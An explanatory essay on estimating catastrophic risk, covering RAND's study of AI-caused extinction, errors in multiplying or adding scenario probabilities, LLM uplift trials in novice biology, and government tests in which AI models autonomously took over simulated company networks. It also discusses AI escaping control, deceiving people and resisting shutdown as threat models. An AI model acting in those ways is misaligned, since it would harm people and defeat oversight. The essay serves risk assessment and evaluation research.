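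RAND answers that it deliberately limited the question to extinction. Vermeer says that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was "not enough for us", so it is unfair to criticise the team for failing to show that AI cannot take over. There are good reasons to study extinction separately. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that it could kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive somewhere.

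But an answer about extinction doesn't cover other catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from a collapse that civilisation can never recover from, and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen gradually while people remained alive and even prosperous. A government deciding whether to stop AI development has to consider all three, as well as disasters that kill billions but leave survivors.

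People who give a single figure for AI risk often blur different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They include 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who describes such figures as wild guesses, and 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each scenario is and still give very different numbers.

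### Several conditions can have one cause

Suppose an adviser gives each of RAND's four conditions a 10 per cent chance of holding by some date. The figure is invented, since the RAND team did not assign any probabilities. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold by then is one in 10,000.

But one change could bring about several of them, just as the war helped end the shortages of material, money and organisation that had held up the atomic bomb. A capable AI with the objective of causing extinction would try to acquire whatever else it needed. The skills that helped it deceive people might also help it break into the systems that control factories, and versatile robots could operate machinery and maintain the AI's hardware. Sienicki and Sienicki add that if important institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may be connected too.

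Suppose instead that the first condition has a 10 per cent chance and that, once it holds, each of the others has a 60 per cent chance. The result is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0216

or about one in 46, which is 216 times as high.

The adviser could give the same four answers in both cases, so someone who asks about the conditions one at a time cannot tell the cases apart. If each of the last three conditions has a 60 per cent chance when the first holds, and about a 4.4 per cent chance when it does not, each has a 10 per cent chance overall. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a forum post on how people model catastrophic risks, gives the only limit that always applies, which is that a disaster that needs several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Here, the four separate figures are consistent with any probability of disaster from zero to 10 per cent.

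The probability of each later condition should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met. People find this hard. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so about 2 per cent overall. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74 per cent. Trump's success in the earlier stages showed that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

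Yudkowsky identifies two other ways a list of stages can mislead. There may be a way to reach the outcome without passing through all of them. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80 per cent will give ten stages a combined probability of about 11 per cent at most, even when every stage is practically certain.

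A low initial figure for Trump might still have been reasonable, as Yudkowsky accepts. Several commenters on the essay objected to the word "fallacy". One, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The method works if the outcome requires every stage and each probability takes the earlier stages into account.

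In a 2021 report on AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe into several steps and multiplied their probabilities. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of that report, gives the result as roughly 5 per cent by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares added some probability for catastrophes that would not include every step. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, even though nobody had a good reason to deploy it. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to asking how catastrophe happens, which the reviewer suspects biases people towards low estimates. The reviewer would instead ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

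RAND's list is open to the same challenge. RAND derived its four conditions from three scenarios, and an AI that took control first might not need all of them. Until someone shows that every route to catastrophe requires all four, multiplying their probabilities gives at most the probability of the routes that do.

### Adding up imagined routes

People who worry about missing routes can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the total risk. Suppose that a workshop thinks of twenty ways in which AI might destroy humanity. The participants have no evidence about any of them, but they give each a 1 per cent chance because anything lower feels overconfident. If the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 per cent. Thinking of ten more raises it to 26 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If the true chance of each were one in 10,000,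 the chance that at least one of the thirty happens would be only 0.3 per cent.

The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by TFD, describes this error. When any one of many routes would be enough, slightly overestimating the probability of each produces a large overestimate of the total. TFD has rarely seen anyone write out the sum. More often, people say there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener to imagine a high total.

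Even experts make such errors in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. Each doctor judged the chance of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live one to ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average answers totalled 164 per cent. The doctors had given too much weight to the outcome they were asked to judge.

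But the same researchers also found that people neglect possibilities that nobody mentions. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to give probabilities for what was causing a young woman's abdominal pain. Half saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. These doctors gave the three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although together they covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" did for the first group.

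Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, had found something similar with diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. People hardly noticed when the researchers left out some of the branches, and they thought a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. So a reader of RAND's three scenarios will probably give too little weight to other routes to catastrophe, and a reader of thirty vivid stories will probably give those stories too much weight.

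Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, that would mean describing how a disaster could fail to happen as carefully as how it could happen. For example, the operators might notice, the AI might run out of money, or its human helpers might change their minds. Each route to disaster also needs some evidence of its own before it adds to the total probability.

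It also helps to check whether the routes share a cause. If all thirty begin with an AI escaping human control, and the chance of that is 5 per cent, then the chance that any of them happens is at most 5 per cent. A shared cause can therefore make a list of routes less alarming. It can also make a list of requirements less reassuring, because one event could meet several of them.

### What a failed search shows

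Suppose that a search finds no workable route. How reassuring this is depends on whether the searchers would have found a route if there was one. Let *p* be the probability that a route exists, as judged before the search, and *d* the chance that this particular search would find it. If the searchers never mistake an unworkable route for a workable one, then after a failed search

*P*(a route exists) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

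Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a route to catastrophe exists, and a search then fails to find one. They should lower their estimate to about 2 per cent if the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing route, but only to about 15 per cent if it had a 30 per cent chance. If the searchers could not have recognised a route, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. These are only probabilities that a route exists, and for a catastrophe to happen, someone or something would still have to take it.

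A search is most likely to succeed when physical quantities limit what anyone can do. Three people with the right training can check whether 12,000 warheads could kill everyone, and others can check their calculations. They are much less likely to find every way an AI might deceive people, and nobody knows how much less likely. If searchers overlook the branches a fault tree leaves out as easily as the people in Fischhoff's experiments did, they are also poor judges of their own thoroughness.

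Who does the searching also matters. RAND's team believed from the start that extinction was implausible, and they deserve credit for reporting results that counted against that view. A team that expected to find a route might have tried harder on the open questions, but it might also have accepted a weaker scenario. It would be better to have both kinds of team work separately, and to include people who have worked in the relevant industries.

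The result of a search can also go out of date. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could cause humanity to lose control. A search that ruled out a path to catastrophe because of any of these weaknesses would need repeating once that weakness disappeared.

Searchers often can't publish the most dangerous routes they considered, so outsiders can't easily check their work. They can still publish who took part, how long they looked, and what kinds of route they left out. Outsiders could also test the searchers, much as airport security services send inspectors through with fake weapons to see how many the screeners catch. An examiner could give a search team an old system with a known but unpublicised flaw and see whether the team finds it. A team that missed most such flaws would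 have little reason to be confident when it found nothing in a new system.

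## Measuring difficulty by experiment

Researchers can sometimes test a barrier by having people or machines try to get past it and counting how many succeed, rather than arguing about whether it would hold. The Nth Country Experiment was an early example. More recent experiments test whether AI reduces the skill needed to do dangerous biology or to break into a computer network.

Nobody can safely test a whole catastrophe, so experimenters pick one barrier and build a harmless stand-in for it. If the participants get past the stand-in, that barrier alone would probably not stop people like them. If they fail, the barrier might still not stop people with more time, more skill or better tools.

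### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience for an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, the participants worked on their own at five tasks that together resemble making a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

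The researchers wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other available resources. Before the trial began, they chose their main measure, the share of each group that completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Dividing the first share by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference.

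AI looked more useful on other measures. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them. The clearest gap was in keeping human cells alive and growing, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

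After the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. This analysis uses more of the data than the main measure, but it is less reliable than one planned in advance, because researchers who have seen their results can choose, even unintentionally, a method that favours the answer they prefer.

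### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent was not statistically significant, so a gap like this could easily arise by chance if AI made no difference. But it could also easily arise if AI made quite a large difference, so the result does not show that AI had no effect.

The 95 per cent interval gives a better idea of what the trial could detect. For the main measure it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios consistent with the data. (The pooled estimate has the same upper end by coincidence.) Since 6.6 per cent of people succeeded without AI, the success rate with AI could be anything from about 1.6 per cent, a quarter as high, to 17 per cent, more than twice as high.

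The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 per cent and the ratio 1.18 instead of 0.79.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, which would have given them plenty of power. With the low rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

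Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems and worked on the trial, the result surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of current risk. They were right to change their minds about how hard the tasks are, because their forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, and only four did. But their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial contradicted their view of AI much less clearly than their view of the tasks.

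Rutherford's critics like to recall experts who thought something harder than it was. These experts made the opposite mistake.

### Novices at a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the first. Researchers at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

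The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Without AI, novices were right about 5 per cent of the time, so their odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 per cent, in line with the "over 17%" that the researchers report. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often as those without it, but they were still wrong more than 80 per cent of the time.

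The two results are compatible because one study tested whether people could find correct answers, and the other whether they could get experiments on living material to work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Legitimate scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the lab.

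Neither study measured the most that the models could do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. METR points out that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, and that it can take months for others to build tools that make a new model more useful. Someone with a strong motive might also try harder than a paid volunteer.

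### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between answering questions about a task and doing it is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words. A baker can write down a recipe for bread but may be unable to explain how the dough should feel when it is ready. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a strong barrier to biological weapons, and that people who worry about AI overrate written instructions.

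Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. One institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it. They made progress only when the designers came to work beside them, and the whole effort took five years. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes a similar case in peaceful science, in which laboratories in Britain and the United States could not reproduce a Moscow group's measurements of the quality of sapphire. The failure led to mistrust between the Moscow group and the other laboratories.

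Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think the barrier is much weaker than it looks. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they warn that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lab inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest kinds require only basic skills. Active Site's trial gives them some support. More than half of the people with no AI managed to keep cells alive, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos can apparently teach some of what text can't.

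A later analysis of the same trial suggests that poor laboratory skills were not the only problem. One of the core tasks began with a planning step that needed only a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group got this step right but only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the laboratory bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the notebooks and found that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41 per cent (12 out of 29), not 21 per cent (12 out of 56).

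Many of the bad plans followed bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped worse with badly written questions. So part of what looked like a barrier of human skill was a software fault that developers have since fixed. Nobody knows how much more successful the novices would have been with better advice, since some of those with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway. The analysis came from SecureBio and RAND, and Mak had co-written SecureBio's essay against the tacit knowledge barrier, published nine days earlier.

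Beyond individual skill, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that a weapon takes several stages, each with its own expertise, and that teams hold knowledge no single member has. The trial didn't test either point. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. Even the nine who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job by themselves.

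The next step would be to repeat the trial with current models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find greater uplift. Tests of AI without novices have had mixed results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the laboratories' actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may not last.

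### When every attempt fails

If 100 people try something dangerous in a safe test and all of them fail, the success rate could still be about 3 per cent.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that the failures do not contradict at the 95 per cent level, set this chance equal to 0.05:

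(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failures the bound is 3/100, or 3 per cent. After ten failures the exact bound is 26 per cent, so a short run of failures rules out very little.

The same arithmetic applies to whoever tries next. If the true rate is 3 per cent and another 100 people each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

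1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.95

If the first hundred attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, the next hundred attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of including a success. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million failures. No trial with human volunteers will ever be that large, so evidence against very rare successes has to come from knowing why people fail.

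The reason for failure also affects whether the attempts are independent. If 100 people fail because the same AI model gives them the same wrong advice, their failures are closer to one observation than to 100, and a single software update could let many of them succeed. Further attempts will keep failing, however, if the cause is that a necessary material does not exist.

The bound also applies only to people like those in the test. Active Site's volunteers were mostly undergraduates working alone for eight weeks. A group with some training and a year to work might do much better. METR expects experiments on teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

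### Measurements expire

A test shows what people or machines can do only at the time of the test. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, learned how quickly such results can become outdated. The institute builds simulated company networks and lets AI models try to take them over without human help.

AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours for the attack. The institute then built harder networks, spending five months on one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*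 (2026) gives the result of 1 December, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the number of runs.

| Reported in 2026 | AI model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, hardened | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened | 11 of 11 completed runs |
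| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, hardened | 12 of 12 |

All three models in the December test came from OpenAI. Anyone who tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported, correctly for that model, that AI could not take over a hardened network. The newer models took over the network the first time the institute tried them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

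Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, even though twelve is a small number. If the true rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of such a run would be less than 5 per cent. Smaller differences between models are harder to interpret. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos succeeded six times on the April network, up from three. But two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later version also solved an industrial network in three of ten attempts. No model had solved that network before, so this is better evidence of progress.

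These tests favored the attacker. In April, Mythos started with access to a network that had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists similar limits for December. Nobody was watching the network, the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version, and a setup error had given the model a head start. The result supports OpenAI's rating of the two newer models as "Critical" for cyber capability, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use them to break into a real company.

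In other ways, the tests may have understated what the models can do. In April the institute capped how much text each run could process. Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher cap.

Forecasts of progress went out of date too. The institute measures the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then improved even faster. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task would have about doubled while the institute was building Zero Energy.

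Some barriers remain. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate at the third level rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge at the hardest level. This result is useful only if readers know which models Irregular tested, because a failure by GPT-6 Astra is little evidence of how its successors will perform.

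Biology trials take longer, so their results are older when they appear. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR counts four new leading models released while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the money.

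METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that is already in use. METR accepts that this works only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the company can still change the model. Once a company has let people download a model, it can't take back the copies if a trial finds a danger six months later.

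## Allowing for mistakes in a safety argument

Once a team has listed the barriers, looked for ways around them and run its experiments, it can turn the results into a safety argument. Suppose the argument concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. The chance that the argument contains an unnoticed mistake is almost certainly greater than that. Ord and colleagues point out that the team has therefore given only the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*, leaving readers to correct for possible mistakes themselves.

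### The formula

Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of *X* has two parts:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them, times the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", the sum becomes

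*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A safety report gives only *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Its readers also need to know how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe is in that case.

Ord and colleagues work through an example in which a solid-looking report gives a risk of one in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even then the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The result is

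*P*(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

Calling the catastrophe impossible barely lowers the total risk. It sets *P*(*X*|*A*) to zero, which removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the total falls from 1.001 in a million to 1 in a million. Once a reported risk is this small, lowering it further gives readers almost no extra safety, and they would gain much more from a better-checked argument.

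An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, just as a pupil can make two mistakes in a sum and get the right answer, so *P*(*X*|not *A*) is usually well below 1.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. If a reported risk is 10 per cent, allowing for a flaw in the argument might change it to 10.001 per cent. That extra one-in-100,000 chance can be ignored if the loss is a broken window, but it deserves attention if the loss is a billion deaths.

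### Theory, model and calculation

Asking where a flaw could be helps us judge how likely it is. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For example, to find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity, builds a model containing the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that seem to matter, and calculates the asteroid's path. The theory and the model need not be exactly true. Newton's theory of gravity isn't, but it is adequate if it predicts the path precisely enough to answer the question.

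If *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is adequate and *C* that the calculations are correct, then

*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M*|*T*) × *P*(*C*)

*C* is treated as independent of the model because people are assumed to be just as likely to make a mistake when they work from a good model as from a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is one in 10,000 for the theory, one in 1,000 for the model and one in 100 for the calculations. Then *P*(*A*) is 0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, and the chance of a flaw is about 1.1 per cent.

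NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units, while the NASA software it worked with expected metric ones. The mistake was in the calculation rather than the theory of gravity. Ord and colleagues think such mistakes are a particular danger when different groups each do part of a calculation.

The predicted yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was wrong because of a failure of the model. The United States exploded the device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that the planners expected 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout made people on nearby islands seriously ill, and the authorities evacuated 236 islanders. It also contaminated 23 Japanese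 fishermen, one of whom died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the designers did not realise how much the fuel, a lithium compound, would add to the yield, and that 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. Ord and colleagues attribute the unexpected yield to the other form, lithium-7, whose contribution the designers had left out of their model. The nuclear physics of the day was good enough to include it. This explanation may be incomplete, since the exact reasons for the miscalculation were still classified in 2014.

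Castle Bravo is worrying because its designers underestimated the yield by a factor of two to four, even though they were experts, worked in a well-tested science and knew the stakes were high. A safety argument with a margin of a million would still hold after an error of that size.

### Kelvin's two mistakes

Ord and colleagues use the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as their example of a failed theory. It is a good example of a flawed argument, but they probably misidentify the flaw.

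Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as molten rock, solidified, and had been cooling from the outside ever since. Temperature rises with depth underground, but it rises less steeply as the cooled layer thickens, so he could use the steepness to estimate how long the Earth had been cooling. He got an age of 24 million to 400 million years and later settled on about 20 million, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

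Radioactivity heats the Earth from inside, but the geologists England, Molnar and Richter show in American Scientist (2007) that this heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from about the outer 100 kilometres, which make up about 5 per cent of the mantle, the thick layer of rock around the Earth's core. Their finding contradicts the usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues also give, that Kelvin went wrong because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

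Kelvin's real mistake was to treat the Earth as rigid throughout. The mantle flows over millions of years, and hot rock carries heat upwards much faster than conduction does. His former assistant John Perry realised in 1894 that the interior might flow, and calculated that if it did so under a thin solid lid, the measurements would fit any age up to two or three billion years. By the definitions of Ord and colleagues, Kelvin's mistake was a failure of the model, because physicists already knew how flowing material carries heat.

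Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate this with a layer of shoemaker's wax that seemed solid but let bullets sink through it over a year. Perry reminded him of the wax. He first tried to persuade Kelvin in private, then published the criticism in *Nature* in 1895. Kelvin was not persuaded, and hardly anyone else took up the idea.

Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of a failed theory. He calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than 100 million years, because physicists did not yet know about nuclear fusion.

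If Kelvin had included radioactivity in his calculation of the Earth's age, he would have corrected an omission but still been wrong by a factor of more than forty. A team that finds and fixes one mistake in a safety argument should not assume that it was the only mistake, or the most important one.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on error rates in published research. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so their true rate could be higher still.

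To estimate how often people make arithmetic mistakes, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where studies suggest that patients get the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, but the researchers doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude better. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors.

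This evidence is a weak guide to how often careful safety work goes wrong. A safety team can spend six months on one argument and then ask critics to look for mistakes, but a nurse on a busy ward can't do that for each dose. More than a third of retractions are for misconduct, not honest error. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, and such errors often don't change the conclusion.

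Safety arguments, however, are more prone to error than ordinary papers in some ways. They may combine several theories, their writers may want a particular answer, and they can be long. One collider safety paper needed about 30 steps, and if each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is about 0.3 per cent. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that there are no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments.

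One in a thousand is therefore a rough guess. But in the example, the correction matters unless the chance of a flaw is well below one in a million, and nothing in the record of human reasoning supports a figure that low for a single long argument.

Anyone who estimates this chance also has to decide what counts as a flaw. If every misprint counts, flaws are common, but finding one is no reason to fear a catastrophe. If only errors that destroy the conclusion count, flaws are much rarer and more serious. The same definition has to apply to both unknown numbers in the formula.

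### Objections to the correction

Critics can reply that uncertainty works in both directions, so a flaw might mean that the risk is lower than reported. Rearranging the formula shows when they are right:

*P*(*X*) − *P*(*X*|*A*) = *P*(not *A*) × [*P*(*X*|not *A*) − *P*(*X*|*A*)]

The correction raises the estimated risk only if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. For a reported risk of one in a billion, nearly any plausible figure for the flawed case is higher. The correction would lower a reported risk of 99.9999 per cent, and it could raise or lower one of 20 per cent.

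The pencil example addresses most of the worry critics may have that the method would forbid everything, because the doubts about dropping the pencil and not dropping it cancel. With a new technology they may not cancel, since somebody has usually described a mechanism for catastrophe that operates only if people go ahead. Someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, and people can dispute that judgment, because an inventive person could describe a mechanism for the pencil too.

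The argument for the correction could itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate what follows. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the reported one in a billion at face value. There is then a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right, and the combined figure is

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Even someone who thinks the method is probably mistaken should multiply the reported risk by about a hundred.

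The complaint that *P*(*X*|not *A*) is close to a guess is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues themselves say that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for colliders. The table shows how much the overall risk depends on this value when the reported risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if catastrophe given a flaw has a chance of 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
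|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

The largest and smallest results differ by a factor of almost a million, so the formula can't measure a risk unless someone has evidence for its inputs. People who quote "one in a million" from the worked example as a finding are misusing it.

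Ord and colleagues respond by working backwards from the largest acceptable risk. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they supposed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the total risk had to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. It is easier to check whether anyone has given a reason to believe the chance is that low than to estimate its exact value.

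One way to judge the risk that remains if a safety report is wrong is to imagine that the team has found an error and withdrawn it. People should be hardly more worried than before the report appeared if nobody ever had a good reason to expect the disaster, but very worried if the report was the only thing that had calmed a well-founded fear. The remaining risk can therefore be quite different for two reports that give the same figure and are equally well checked.

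### A second argument

A second argument can reduce the danger from a flaw in the first, because only one of them needs to be sound. Suppose each argument gives a risk of one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. Suppose the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if neither argument is sound. The total risk is then about two in a billion, compared with one in a million for a single argument.

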